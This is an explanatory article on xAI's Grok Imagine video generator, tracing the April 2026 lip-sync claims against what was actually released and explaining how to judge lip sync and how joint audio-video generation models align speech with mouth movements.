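# Grok Imagine's April 2026 video model and how to judge its lip sync

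## What Grok Imagine is and why lip sync is hard

Grok Imagine is the image and video generator built into Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company xAI. In April 2026 Musk presented an upgraded version and said its lip sync and sound were much better. Lip sync is how well a speaker's visible lips match the speech heard, in both timing and mouth shape. It was a known weakness. Two months earlier, the technology site TechSpot (2026) had reviewed the clips xAI chose to demonstrate the previous version's audio and concluded that lip syncing "remains a challenge for generative AI".

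### What the tool does and who can use it

A user types a description of a scene, or uploads a picture and describes what should happen in it, and receives a clip some seconds long with its own soundtrack. The first method is called text-to-video and the second image-to-video. The choice can affect how difficult lip sync is. In text-to-video, the model generates the face and framing, and the result may be an easy shot, with the speaker small or half turned away. In image-to-video, the starting picture fixes the face. If the mouth in the picture is shut, the model has to generate the teeth and tongue that appear when the person talks, and keep the person recognisable while the jaw moves. xAI's developer documentation page *Video Overview* lists two further modes, editing an existing video and guiding a new one with reference images.

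The clips come with native audio, which means that the video model generates the sound itself, rather than someone adding it later with a separate tool. In version 1.0, released in February 2026, this audio could include dialogue, sound effects and music, according to *xAI’s Cost-Effective Video Generator*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Native audio doesn't guarantee that the lips match the words, and a separate dubbing tool can also get them to match.

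Grok Imagine is available on Grok's website, in its iPhone and Android apps, and through an API, which lets developers' programs send requests to the model for a per-use fee. xAI's *Grok Imagine Video 1.5* (2026), the June announcement of a later version, lists all of these. People can also prompt Grok for clips on X, the social network that belongs to the same company. Others use the model through other companies' products. xAI's *Grok Imagine API* (2026) quotes several partners that have built it into theirs, including HeyGen, which makes AI video tools.

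Free access to Grok Imagine has changed over time. In October 2025 xAI made that month's version free on all its products. The British edition of International Business Times reported that free users got ten credits a day, while subscribers got higher resolution and more modes. In January 2026, after users had made sexualised images of real people, X restricted image generation through Grok's replies on the network to paying subscribers, though the app and the website still offered it free. BASENOR's *Grok Imagine Is Improving Daily*, an undated post on the blog of a seller of Tesla accessories, describes basic access as free to any X user and puts the developers' price at $0.05 per second of video. The post is a weak source for terms that change this often, so free access is worth checking on the day of use.

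### One company, three names

Musk founded xAI, which makes Grok Imagine, in March 2023. His rocket and satellite company, SpaceX, bought it on February 2, 2026, and xAI became a wholly owned subsidiary. In May, after the April announcement of the video model, Musk said that xAI would cease to exist as a separate company, and in July it became SpaceXAI. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) used the new name on July 8 in reporting a new Grok model.

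The company took its present name, SpaceX Super Intelligence (SpaceXSI), in October 2026. President Trump had told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "AI", and on October 4 Musk agreed to a suggestion on X that the company do the same. Its website and legal terms used the new name by October 13. Announcements and press reports up to April 2026 call the company xAI, so a search covering the product's whole history needs to include all three names.

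### The versions before April 2026

Grok Imagine first came out in August 2025. According to BASENOR's *Grok Imagine Now Generates Videos* (2026), xAI at first offered it only on iPhones and iPads, to subscribers of SuperGrok and Premium+ (the paid tiers of Grok and X), and its video resolution was 480p. At that resolution, a landscape frame is 480 lines tall. A face that takes up a third of the height is 160 lines tall, and the lips get perhaps fifteen of those, which leaves very little room to show the mouth movements of speech.

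Version 0.9 followed on October 7, 2025, with synchronized sound as a new selling point. xAI's post listed audio generation among the upgrades over version 0.1, so the earlier version presumably made some sound too. The Korean outlet Startup Recipe, which reproduced the company's posts, wrote that 0.9 could make a person speak in time with their mouth movements, and even sing. One clip xAI posted to demonstrate the sound featured a dragon. Sync errors are harder to notice with a dragon, because its roar only has to start at about the moment its jaws open, and viewers don't know what shape its mouth should make partway through.

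Business Today's *Grok AI to now generate 10 second videos with better audio* (2026) reported on January 22 that Musk had announced longer clips, writing, "Grok Imagine now does 10 second videos with better video and much better audio." Developers got API access on January 28. On February 2, the day of the SpaceX purchase, xAI announced version 1.0, with ten-second clips, 720p resolution and "dramatically better audio", and Musk said it was in wide release, according to Storyboard18 (2026). At 720p, the lips in the example above span about twenty-two lines instead of fifteen.

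According to the same post, Grok Imagine had generated 1.245 billion videos in the previous 30 days, or about 41 million a day. This is the company's own count, which the press repeated. If it is roughly right, the tool was heavily used before the April upgrade, but the figure doesn't show how many of those videos contained a person talking.

Accounts of how well version 1.0 handled speech differed depending on whether the writer relied on the feature list or the clips. A second article, from Business Today (2026), reported that the model generates and syncs its audio automatically. TechSpot watched two xAI clips with expressive, voiced characters and found that the lip sync fell short. It also reported a complaint from Oliver Campbell, a user who works at the game company Capcom, that the picture degraded over time and got "very messy at 10 seconds". Campbell was describing a fast-moving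 cartoon character in a realistic scene, not a conversation, but the same problem could affect a line of dialogue long enough to run into those last seconds.

In March, Grok Imagine gained "Extend from Frame", which, according to BASENOR, let users chain clips into videos of up to 15 seconds. Guodong Zhang, a co-founder who headed xAI's Imagine team, left early that month. Then OpenAI discontinued Sora, its rival video generator, and on March 25 Musk promised that "the next Grok Imagine release will be epic", as Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI ‘Doubling Down’ on AI Videos After OpenAI Nixes Sora* (2026) reported. Around the same time, Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk Teases 'Big' Update For Grok Imagine* listed synchronized audio with lip sync among the tool's existing features.

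xAI listed lip sync as a feature before the April upgrade, and it had announced better audio in October, January and February. It did so again in June, describing speech as "clearer and better synced". Each of these announcements compares a version with the one before it. Real improvements can start from a very low point, so a reader who knows only that version 1.5 beats version 1.0 can't tell whether either would pass for a filmed person. xAI's January post on the API gives figures for ranking, speed, price and video editing quality, but none for how well speech matches lip movements.

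### Why p, b and m expose errors

A phoneme is a distinct speech sound, such as the *b* that tells "bat" from "pat". A viseme is the mouth shape seen when one or more phonemes are spoken. English has around forty phonemes and far fewer visemes, because much of speech is produced out of sight, behind the teeth or in the throat. "Pat", "bat" and "mat" sound different but look almost the same, because the lips close completely for *p*, *b* and *m*. A model that animates a face can therefore use the same mouth shape for several sounds, but it must show the lips closing for every *p*, *b* and *m*.

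The sentence "Bob may buy me a puppy" has seven *b*, *m* and *p* sounds in seven syllables. At an ordinary pace it takes about a second and a half to say, and the lips must meet six times rather than seven, because they stay shut from the end of "Bob" into the start of "may". Each closure lasts less than a tenth of a second, or about two frames of video at 24 frames per second, a common rate. If the model smooths the motion of the mouth a little too much, the lips come close without touching, and the viewer sees someone produce a *b* with an open mouth, which no human speaker can do.

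By contrast, the sentence "She is sitting in her chair" never requires the lips to touch. The tongue makes nearly all the consonants, and a mouth that opens and shuts roughly with the loudness of the voice will look acceptable to most people. A demonstration clip with a line like that is weak evidence of good lip sync, and whoever picks the line can make a model look better or worse than it is.

Two further facts about speech make lip sync harder than matching each sound to a fixed picture. First, the shape of the mouth depends on neighbouring sounds. The lips are spread during the *s* in "see" but already rounding for the vowel during the *s* in "sue", so the model has to draw the same sound differently depending on what follows. Second, a consonant isn't always heard at the moment its mouth shape is most visible. The lips close silently for the *p* that begins "puppy" and the burst of sound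 comes as they open, whereas the hum of an *m* comes while they are shut. A model that aligned both sounds with closed lips would get *m* right and *p* wrong.

### Three different faults

People who complain that a clip is "out of sync" may mean any of three things, and it pays to find out which.

Even when every mouth shape is correct, the speech can run ahead of the lips or behind them. This gap, measured in milliseconds, is called the sync offset. A syllable in the sentence about the puppy lasts roughly 200 milliseconds, so if the sound is that late, each syllable falls on the mouth shape of the next. A constant gap is the easiest fault to repair, since anyone with a video editor can slide the soundtrack until it fits. If the gap grows during the clip, sliding the soundtrack only moves the error to a different part of the clip.

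Shifting the soundtrack can't fix wrong mouth shapes. Even when the jaw starts and stops with the voice, the lips may stay apart on "Bob" or spread on "sue", and the clip contains no correct picture to match to the sound. The user has to generate the clip again or run it through a tool that redraws the mouth.

Finally, the wrong person can speak. When two people are in the frame and one has a line, the other's lips may move, both people's lips may move, or the voice may play while both mouths stay closed. A clip like this can have a sync offset of zero and well-drawn lips and still be useless. Clips with one face in view rarely test for this problem, though even there the voice can seem not to come from the speaker. On April 9, 2026, Musk posted a ten-second clip of himself in a yukata, showing off a Shiba Inu. International Business Times' *(VIDEO) Elon Musk Posts Grok Imagine Video* (2026)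 praised Grok Imagine for accurate lip sync but attributed the clip's opening line, "It's Elon Musk", to a voice-over. Perhaps the reporter used the word loosely, but a voice-over needs no lip sync, so praise that doesn't distinguish the two should not count for much.

### Why viewers notice

Most people could not describe what a mouth does on a *p*, but they still notice lip sync errors because they use lip movements to help them understand speech. Seeing a speaker's face makes it easier to follow them in a noisy room, and people continue to use lip movements when the room is quiet.

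The best-known demonstration is the McGurk effect, in which seeing someone say one syllable changes which syllable people hear. In 1976 the psychologists Harry McGurk and John MacDonald dubbed a voice repeating "ba" onto film of a person saying "ga". Most adults heard "da", but when they listened without the picture, they heard "ba" correctly. The reverse pairing, a "ga" voice on "ba" lips, often led people to report a mixture such as "gabga", as if they had to include the *b* because they had seen the lips close. The effect is much stronger in some people than in others, and knowing about it does not make it go away.

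This means that a badly drawn mouth in a generated clip can make good audio sound wrong. If the soundtrack has a clean "ba" but the lips never meet, some viewers will hear "da" or "tha" and conclude that the voice is slurred. Better lip movements can also make an unchanged soundtrack seem clearer. In April Musk claimed both better lip sync and better sound, which are therefore hard to judge separately while watching. Listening to the clip once with eyes closed helps, because anything still unclear then comes from the audio.

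## What was announced in April 2026 and what was shipped

The date, exact wording, clip and view count of the post in which Musk claimed better lip sync are unconfirmed. BASENOR's *xAI Imagine 2.0* (2026) and the International Business Times report on the Shiba Inu clip both cover some of his April 2026 posts about Grok Imagine, but neither quotes him on lip sync. On April 3, Musk did promise better speech and audio in a model that xAI was still training.

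On X, a "new version" can mean a feature that everyone can use, one that only some subscribers have, or one that doesn't exist yet. Readers can check which it is by comparing the original post and its time stamp with the company's news page, its developer documentation and the app. For the April promises, those checks turn up a release in June and another at the end of July.

### The April posts

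Musk had raised expectations on March 25, in the week OpenAI discontinued Sora. Bloomberg reported that he wrote, "We are doubling down." He shared a series of AI-generated videos the same day. Free Press Journal expected the coming update to improve image quality and make the tool follow instructions more closely. Speech came up the following week.

BASENOR lists three posts by Musk from April 3, at 01:20, 04:22 and 08:13 UTC (Thursday evening to early Friday in Texas). In one, he wrote that small improvements were shipping often and that a much larger release, Imagine 2.0, needed a few more weeks of training. He said it would bring major upgrades to speech, audio, and the consistency of faces and details. In the others, he said that users could now choose between speed and quality when generating images, and that a Pro mode with 1080p images and video would come later in April.

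BASENOR's account of these posts does not mention lips. The blog itself linked the speech upgrade to the picture by describing the existing fault as audio that "doesn't quite match the visual output", which someone retelling the post could easily have turned into a claim about lip sync. Musk may also have made the claim in another April post, so it is safer to treat the wording as a paraphrase until someone finds the original.

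Later on April 3, at 19:31 UTC, xAI launched Quality mode, an image model, on the web and in its mobile apps. xAI advertised lifelike lighting, better text in several languages and a better grasp of brands and places, and it kept the previous model as Speed mode. An image model can improve the still picture that a speaking clip starts from, but it doesn't move the mouth or produce a voice. BASENOR nevertheless wrote that Quality mode delivered several of the promised upgrades, and readers who read no further might have thought that Imagine 2.0 had partly arrived.

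Musk posted two demonstration videos at 22:58 and 22:59 UTC the same day. BASENOR's *Grok Imagine* (2026) called the posts "light on technical detail" and doesn't indicate that anyone speaks in the videos. Soon afterwards, Musk promoted voice input, which lets young children who can't type say their prompts aloud. This feature uses the user's voice, not the voice in the clip, but someone summarizing "new voice features" could easily confuse the two.

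It is unclear whether the April 9 clip of Musk with the Shiba Inu was made with the new model. Musk gave the clip no caption, and his post a few minutes earlier credited Grok Imagine without naming a new version. The praise for the tool's lip sync came from an International Business Times reporter. The same reporter wrote that xAI had rolled out the tool "earlier this year", when it had come out in August 2025, so the article is a poor guide to versions. The language of the clip is also unclear, because the article gives Musk's lines in English but mentions English subtitles and a Japanese user surprised to see him speaking Japanese.

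One change to sound did reach users that month. BASENOR's *Grok Video Extensions Get Smarter* (2026) reports that around April 20, xAI changed how the tool extends a clip. Previously, the model continued from the last frame without fully taking in the original prompt or soundtrack, so the added seconds could sound different from the original clip. After the update, it could use both the prompt and the source clip. This may keep a speaking character's voice the same past the join, but it is no reason to expect better lip sync.

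### What arrived, and when

On June 3, xAI announced a preview of its next numbered video model, Grok Imagine Video 1.5. Vercel's *Grok Imagine Video 1.5 Preview* gives May 30 as the release date on Vercel's own service, which offers developers many companies' models. The preview turned a single still image into a short video, and xAI offered it through the API, according to the AI news site The Decoder. In the first days of June, the Grok app still used an older model.

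The general release, for all eligible users, followed on June 16. Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Docs* (2026), a log of changes to xAI's developer pages, supports this date without relying on the announcement. It records the removal of "preview" from the model's name at 04:17 UTC on June 17, which was still the evening of June 16 in California. Prices and rate limits stayed the same. A log like this can confirm that developers can request a model under a given name, but not that the model is good or even different from the preview.

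App users got a variant called Video 1.5 Fast. By xAI's figures, it makes a six-second 720p clip in about 25 seconds, compared with more than 40 for the previous model. The company said that speech had improved but didn't report lip-sync quality separately for each variant. Two reviews of "Grok Imagine 1.5" written in June could have described different models if one reviewer used the API and the other used the iPhone app.

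Neither of them could make 1080p video. WinBuzzer's *AI VIdeo* (2026) noted on June 18 that the model was still limited to 720p and called this the clearest barrier to professional use. Musk had promised 1080p video for April, but it came to Video 1.5 on July 31, three months late, and xAI did not call it a Pro mode. If a face fills a third of the frame's height, its lips now span about 34 rows of pixels instead of 22. The added detail can make it clearer whether the lips touch on a *b*, but it doesn't correct their timing.

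The same release, described in xAI's *Imagine Video 1.5 with References* (2026), added text-to-video to a model that had previously needed a starting image. It also let users supply references, which can include up to seven images to keep a face, product or place consistent and a voice sample to keep a character sounding the same across scenes. A consistent voice does not guarantee that the character's lips will match the speech.

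Text-to-video and 1080p were available immediately on the website and in the iPhone and Android apps. References were available first to US subscribers to SuperGrok Plus and SuperGrok Heavy, on the website and on iPhones, and xAI said that other tiers would follow within days. Developers had to request access to voice references. BASENOR's *Grok Imagine Video 1.5 Explained* (2026) described these terms less precisely, limiting all the new features in the apps to those US subscribers and describing voice references as live in the API. Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Website* (2026), a log of changes to the company's site, matches xAI's account on both points.

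On August 1, xAI switched the sample code in its documentation from the older video model to Video 1.5, according to Tech Dev Notes. Developers who copied a sample in July may therefore have tested the older model without noticing. By August 6, xAI had added that text-to-video first makes a picture and then animates it within one request, according to Tech Dev Notes. This uses the existing animation step, so it gives no reason to expect better lip sync from text-to-video. The same update listed preset voices as generally available, but developers who wanted to use their own audio files had to be trusted partners and request access.

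The "2.0" label appeared on August 7, when xAI's *Image 2.0* (2026) introduced a model for making and editing still images rather than video. That model became the new Quality mode. On September 5, xAI released an improved video agent, the software that interprets a prompt and plans the shots, and said that the agent used Image 2.0. The company still called the video product 1.5.

| Said in March or April | What arrived | When |
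|---|---|---|
| An "epic" next release (March 25) | Too vague to check | No date given |
| A choice between speed and quality for images (April 3) | Quality mode, on the web and mobile | April 3 |
| A Pro mode with 1080p images and video, later in April (April 3) | 1080p video in Video 1.5, without the Pro name | July 31 |
| Imagine 2.0, after a few more weeks of training (April 3) | Image 2.0, for still pictures; the video model was still 1.5 on September 5 | August 7 |
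| Better speech and audio, as part of Imagine 2.0 (April 3) | Video 1.5, with better speech by xAI's own account | Preview June 3, general release June 16 |
| More consistent faces and details, as part of Imagine 2.0 (April 3) | Reference images that hold a face across scenes | July 31, some US subscribers first |

The last two rows depend on the assumption that Video 1.5 contains the speech and face upgrades Musk promised for Imagine 2.0.

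### Was the April model Video 1.5?

It is reasonable to infer that Video 1.5 is the model Musk was talking about in April, but no source states this. xAI compared Video 1.5 only with "the previous model" in its June post, and it did not mention Imagine 2.0 in that post or its July one.

The main evidence that version 1.5 is the model Musk announced in April is that the aims match. Musk promised better speech, audio and faces, and in June xAI advertised better speech and audio, with fewer distortions as people and objects move. The timing fits only loosely, since the preview came about two months after Musk said that training needed a few more weeks. Coverage of the June preview names version 1.0 as its predecessor, so there was no other numbered model in between. If xAI expected to call the model 2.0, it could well have settled for 1.5 when the improvement was smaller than it had hoped.

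The version number is also the best reason for doubt, because xAI may have trained a separate 2.0 video model and never released it, with Video 1.5 as a stopgap. If Musk did post a clip in April to show off better lip sync, it need not have come from a new model. He had said that small improvements were reaching users all the time, so the clip could have come from an updated version of the public 1.0 model or from an early, unreleased build of Video 1.5.

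Until someone finds the post, tests of Video 1.5 are good evidence about what people could use from June onwards but weaker evidence about Musk's claim in April. To judge that claim, you would need to know which model made the clip, and X doesn't require anyone to disclose that.

### What a demonstration clip and a view count can show

A good demonstration clip, if nobody edited it afterwards, shows that the model can produce that result but not how often it does. Suppose a model gets the lips right in one clip out of ten. Someone who generates thirty clips has about a 96% chance of getting at least one good one to post (1 − 0.9^30), while a user who copies the prompt and tries once has a 10% chance. At the speed xAI gives for Video 1.5 Fast, generating thirty clips of six seconds each takes less than a quarter of an hour.

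A model that succeeds nine times out of ten and one that succeeds far less often could produce the same clip. To tell them apart, a viewer needs to know how many attempts were made, and people who post demonstrations rarely say. The prompt and any starting image would also help, as would the original file, because an editor can shift the soundtrack or cut away from a badly drawn mouth.

A chosen clip is more informative when it has visible faults. TechSpot found poor lip sync in the clips xAI had picked to show off version 1.0's audio. The most likely explanations were that better clips were hard to get or that nobody at the company had looked closely at the mouths. In October Musk shared the first episode of an AI-made *Odyssey*, which also showed common faults of AI video, according to 环球网's *马斯克分享AI版《奥德赛》首集，AI视频常见问题集中显现* (2026), a Chinese news report that cites Mashable.

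The words spoken in a clip also limit how well it tests lip sync. If the Shiba Inu clip is in English, the fourteen words that International Business Times quotes from it contain only two sounds that require closed lips, the *m* in "Musk" and the *m* in "my". The first is in a line that the reporter calls a voice-over, and the second may be too. The only line that the reporter clearly attributes to Musk on screen, "Look at this guy, isn't he cool?", has no *p*, *b* or *m*, so it is as easy a test as the sentence about the chair.

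View counts are even weaker evidence. X counts a view when a post appears on someone's screen, even with the sound off, and nobody can judge lip sync without sound. Views also depend heavily on who is posting. The Shiba Inu clip, posted by an account that International Business Times credited with over 200 million followers, had more than 2.2 million views within hours. Musk's April 3 post about the coming Pro mode, which mainly announced a higher resolution, had nearly 1.8 million within hours. The two figures are close enough that the dog video's quality can't explain much of its reach.

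Likes are no more specific. The dog clip had about 13,000, roughly one for every 170 views, but people were reacting to Musk and the dog. The replies were full of hearts, jokes about Dogecoin and delight at the yukata.

A view count could still help identify the missing post, but only if we know when it was recorded, because views keep rising. For example, BASENOR recorded 1.09 million views for the Imagine 2.0 post soon after it went up, and the count will have changed since. The missing post's URL or exact timestamp would identify it much better.

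### The November layoffs

The company cut most of its video team less than eight months after Musk wrote that it was doubling down on video. The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team* reported that around 60 people who had worked on Grok Imagine lost their jobs within a week. The article cites people familiar with the situation, not a company announcement.

On November 13, 2026, 钛媒体's *报道称SpaceX裁撤Grok Imagine视频团队约60名员工，仅留少数人员维持产品* and 界面's *SpaceX AI据悉在Grok Imagine视频团队裁员60人* both reported about 60 layoffs on the Grok Imagine video team. Both repeat earlier reporting, so they add little independent support.

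According to 钛媒体, which cited people familiar with the matter, the reason was that the company was moving its resources to AI coding tools and to Grok Bot, an agent product.

Grok Imagine was still open to users on November 13, with a handful of employees left to run it. 界面 described the product's future without a dedicated development team as highly uncertain. If the company was still working on a 2.0 video model, most of the people who would have finished it have left.

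## How a video model makes speech and lips agree

xAI has published very little about how Grok Imagine matches a mouth to a voice. Its fullest statement is one sentence in the June announcement of Video 1.5, where xAI wrote that the model makes dialogue, background sound and effects "in the same pass", timed to the action. The announcement describes no architecture or training data and links to no technical paper, and no such paper seems to exist for any version. xAI was just as silent about how it built version 1.0, according to *xAI’s Cost-Effective Video Generator*. Its February post on that version, which The Tech Outlook's *xAI officially introduces Grok Imagine 1.0* (2026) reproduced, named no method either.

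The June sentence is also ambiguous. It lists three kinds of sound, so it could mean only that one pass makes the whole soundtrack after another has made the picture. In January xAI had advertised "native video-audio generation", which makes it likelier that the model generates picture and sound together. Segmind, a reseller, states this outright on its product page, *Grok Imagine Video 1.5 Text to Video*, and adds that the model runs on an xAI engine called Aurora, which renders each clip frame by frame. xAI mentions neither point in its own announcements of the model, so both need confirmation. If the model does render frame by frame, it differs from the models described below, which work on all the frames of a clip at once.

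The steps that follow come from models whose makers have published technical reports. xAI's model may differ at any of them.

### Three routes to a talking face

A developer can make the picture first and fit sound to it. This works well for a slamming door, because the picture shows exactly when the noise must start. In *MOVA* (2026), the SII-OpenMOSS team, a largely Shanghai-based research group, compared its joint model with a pipeline in which one model made a silent video and another added sound. The pipeline had the smallest general timing error of all the systems tested, 0.260 against 0.351 for the best version of MOVA, but the pipeline couldn't produce intelligible speech.

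Speech is hard to add to a finished video because the mouth movements are already fixed. Lip movements don't show exactly which words a person said ("pat", "bat" and "mat" look alike), and a video model working without a script may have produced movements that fit no sentence. A speech model then has to stretch and squeeze the words to fit, or play them over mouth shapes that don't match.

The reverse route starts with finished speech and animates a face to match it. Dubbing and avatar tools work this way because they can't change the words. The voice stays clear, and the errors appear in the picture instead. Many of these tools redraw the mouth in existing footage and take the person's appearance from reference frames, but they can copy too much from those frames. *ComplexSync* (2026) reports that in a model trained in the usual way, information leaked in from the reference frames, the lips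 often took the wrong shape, and some of the teeth were direct copies. If the person in the reference frame is halfway through an "ee", the model can copy that mouth shape even when it doesn't match the sound.

Timing may no longer be the main difficulty with this approach. *LiveSync* (2026) reports that adding its model's components one after another raised an automatic sync score only from 8.938 to 9.138, while a standard measure of picture error fell from 28.5 to 16.6. The remaining visible differences were mostly in how far the mouth opened, the outline of the lips and the detail inside the mouth, especially on stylised faces and faces turned from the camera.

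In *LTX-2*, HaCohen, Brazowski and colleagues (2026) object to both routes because sound and picture affect each other. The voice mostly determines how the lips move, but the room determines the echo, and a speech-first system has to produce the echo before the room exists. Their model, from the Israeli company Lightricks, therefore produces picture and sound in one process, called joint generation.

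Joint generation produces its own typical errors. HaCohen and colleagues' model sometimes gives a line to the wrong character in scenes with several speakers, and the sync can drift in clips longer than about 20 seconds. ByteDance Seed's *Seedance 1.5 pro* (2025), a report on a commercial model from TikTok's parent company, lists speech without lip movement and mouths that move when they shouldn't as common failures.

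The SII-OpenMOSS team suggests that the sound tends to follow the picture in a close-up, because the mouth is so prominent, and that the picture tends to follow the sound when the speaker is far away. The team didn't test this, but if it is right, one model could make different kinds of lip sync errors depending on the framing.

### Joint generation, step by step

The clearest published explanation of how to make speech and lips agree is the paper on *Ovi*, an open model from Character AI and Yale that makes five-second clips of 720 by 720 pixels (Low, Wang and Katyal, 2025).

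Raw video contains too many numbers to work on directly, so an encoder compresses it into latents, which are compact numerical codes. Ovi's encoder turns 121 frames into 31 positions in time. Each position after the first covers four frames, and each code within it covers a block of 16 by 16 pixels. In the earlier example of a face filling a third of a 720-line frame, the lips were about 22 lines tall, which is less than one and a half blocks. One or two of these codes therefore have to capture any thin gap between the lips.

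A second encoder handles the sound. It takes a spectrogram, a chart of the sound's energy at each pitch over time, and turns five seconds of it into 157 positions. Unlike the video positions, these have a place in time but no height or width.

To train the model, the developers mix the latents of a real clip with random noise and have a network work out how to get back. This method is called flow matching. The mixture is

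$$z_t^m = (1-t)\,z_0^m + t\,z_1^m$$

where $m$ is either $v$ for video or $a$ for audio, $z_1^m$ stands for the latents of the real clip, $z_0^m$ is pure noise of the same size, and $t$ is a number drawn at random between 0 and 1. At $t=0$ the mixture is all noise, and at $t=1$ it is the clean clip. The network has to keep this quantity small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m\in\{v,a\}} \lambda_m\, \mathbb{E}\left[\left\| u_\theta^m(z_t^v, z_t^a, t, c) - (z_1^m - z_0^m) \right\|^2\right]$$

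$u_\theta^m$ is the network's prediction for stream $m$, and $\theta$ is the network's adjustable weights. The network receives both noisy streams, the value of $t$, and $c$, a numerical version of the text prompt. The correct answer is $z_1^m - z_0^m$, the direction from the noise to the real clip. The squared double bars add up the squared errors over all the numbers in the latents, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages the result over training clips, noise samples and values of $t$. The factors $\lambda_m$ set how much each stream counts, and Ovi uses 0.85 for video and 0.15 for audio. The total, $\mathcal{L}$, is called the loss.

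For example, suppose a single clean value is 3, the noise is −1 and $t$ is 0.25. The mixture is 0.75 × (−1) + 0.25 × 3 = 0, and the correct direction is 3 − (−1) = 4. Moving from 0 in that direction for the remaining 0.75 of the way gives 0.75 × 4 = 3, the clean value.

The formula has no term for lips or timing, and Low and colleagues add no separate penalty for bad sync. They rely on each stream containing clues about the other. Say the picture is so noisy that the mouth is a blur, but the soundtrack still has traces of a *b*. A network that uses the sound to infer closed lips will make a smaller error on the picture than one that ignores it, so training pushes the network to use the sound.

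The pressure is weak, though, because lips 22 lines tall and about twice as wide cover roughly a five-hundredth of a 720 by 720 frame, and the loss also counts errors in the background. *SyncDPO* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that squared error measures how well a model reconstructs a clip overall and penalises small timing mistakes too lightly.

The network that makes the prediction is a transformer, a stack of similar blocks. Each block uses attention to move information between positions. Every position has a query and a key, and the better one position's query matches another's key, the more information flows to the first from the second. In Ovi, each block applies attention within the video and within the audio, then between each of them and the text, and then between video and audio. Ovi has 30 blocks, so picture and sound exchange information 30 times on every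 pass through the network.

Low and colleagues mapped which parts of the picture the audio attends to. The mouth stood out for speech, and the drums for drumming. Ma, Lang and colleagues (2026) examined the same model in *Improving Joint Audio-Video Generation with Cross-Modal Context Learning*. They found that background parts of the picture attended heavily to the last audio position, whatever it contained, and that background sound attended to random places in the picture. Most of the picture has nothing to do with the voice, but each part must still attend to some part of the audio.

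To generate a new clip, the model starts with noise in both streams. It predicts a direction for each stream, moves each a small step in that direction, and repeats until $t$ reaches 1. A decoder then turns the video latents into frames. Another decoder turns the audio latents into a spectrogram, and a separate network called a vocoder converts the spectrogram into a sound wave.

Many models also use a technique called guidance to strengthen the effect of the prompt during generation. They make one prediction with the prompt and one without it, then amplify the difference. HaCohen and colleagues also apply guidance between sound and picture. They predict the picture with and without access to the sound, amplify the difference, and do the same for the sound using the picture. They report that stronger guidance improves sync, but give no figures for the improvement.

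### How picture and sound share a clock

To match each sound to the right mouth shape, the network must identify which audio and video positions belong to the same moment. Transformers commonly mark order with rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates the numbers in each query and key by an angle proportional to its position in the sequence. The match between a query and a key then depends on the difference between their angles, so the network treats two positions with the same number as simultaneous. When one stream has 31 positions and the other has 157, the same number refers to different moments in each stream.

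Ovi's video runs at 24 frames per second, so each frame lasts 1,000 ÷ 24 = 41.7 milliseconds (ms). Each video position holds four frames and lasts 166.7 ms, except position 0, which holds only the opening frame, so 31 positions hold 1 + 30 × 4 = 121 frames. The audio has 16,000 samples per second and one position for every 512 samples, so each audio position lasts 32 ms. One video position therefore lasts about as long as 5.2 audio positions (166.7 ÷ 32).

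If the opening frame is frame 0, video position 10 holds frames 37 to 40. Those frames run from 37 ÷ 24 = 1.542 seconds to 41 ÷ 24 = 1.708 seconds. Dividing both times by 0.032 gives 48.2 and 53.4, so the matching sound is in audio positions 48 to 53, though 48 and 53 only partly overlap the frames. Without a correction, RoPE would pair video position 10 with audio position 10, which covers sound from about 1.3 seconds earlier.

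Low and colleagues correct this by multiplying the audio positions by 31/157, or about 0.197. Audio position 51 then becomes about 10, which lines up with video position 10. The fit isn't perfect, because the scale doesn't account for the short position at the start. By the same arithmetic, the last video position lines up with sound about 80 ms (two to three audio positions) too early. This error is the same in every clip, so the network can learn to compensate for it.

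The other models use variations on this. MOVA stretches the video positions instead of shrinking the audio ones. LTX-2 has one audio position for about every 40 ms, which is nearly the length of a frame. When its audio and video streams attend to each other, it uses only their positions in time, not height or width.

Ma and colleagues add a restriction that lets each video position attend only to nearby sound. The window holds three times as many audio positions as fit in one video position. With Ovi's numbers, that would be 15, or just under half a second. Some room on either side is useful because the lips prepare for the next sound, as they do during the *s* of "sue".

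Aligning the audio and video timelines doesn't determine the timing within a position. A lip closure lasts less than 100 ms, while one of Ovi's video positions lasts 166.7 ms. The mouth can close and reopen within one position, so the latents have to encode the movement and the decoder has to reproduce it on the right frames.

### What the open models have in common

Ovi, LTX-2 and MOVA all link one transformer for video to another for audio, but they divide their weights between the two differently. Ovi's transformers have the same architecture and about 5 billion weights each, and their equal size lets them exchange information without translation layers. HaCohen and colleagues gave LTX-2 14 billion weights for video and 5 billion for audio because they reasoned that pictures hold more information. MOVA's split is more uneven still. Its video model uses 14 billion weights at a time, its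 audio model has 1.3 billion, and a "bridge" of 2.6 billion connects them. None of the three reports tests whether this balance affects lip sync.

The developers also saved work by starting from existing video models. Low and colleagues trained Ovi's audio half from scratch on hundreds of thousands of hours of sound, mostly speech, then trained the two halves together on millions of video clips. During joint training, they kept about half of the 11 billion weights fixed to save memory and preserve what the halves had already learned. The SII-OpenMOSS team updated MOVA's video model, audio model and bridge together from the start of joint training, because training the bridge alone first had soon stopped improving results.

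MOVA's joint training took 42 days on 1,024 processors. It began with about 61,500 hours of varied video at low resolution, continued with 37,600 hours of better material, and ended with 11,000 hours at 720p. HaCohen and colleagues don't give the size of their data. They used clips with informative sound from an earlier dataset and wrote new captions that transcribe the dialogue and identify the speaker, language and accent. These captions matter for scenes with two people, since a model can't learn who says a line if the caption gives only the words.

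### What the component tests found

Researchers usually find out whether part of a model matters by removing or changing it and measuring again. Ovi's report contains one such test, of the text encoder, but that test measures only the sound. The LTX-2 report has no such test with figures for sync, and the Seedance report describes its training in general terms without isolating any part. The useful tests come from MOVA and less well-known models.

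The scores below come from SyncNet, a network trained to judge whether a mouth and a voice match. Higher scores are better. Ma and colleagues made the first three changes one after another and scored them all on the same clips, so those rows are comparable. The last row comes from a different model and different clips.

| What changed | Source | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared clock and short attention window added | Ma and colleagues | 4.53 | 5.05 |
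| Learned background positions replaced an on/off switch between streams | Ma and colleagues | 5.05 | 5.62 |
| Guidance based on those background positions added | Ma and colleagues | 5.62 | 6.14 |
| Guidance between streams raised from 1.0 to 3.5 | SII-OpenMOSS team | 6.28 | 7.80 |

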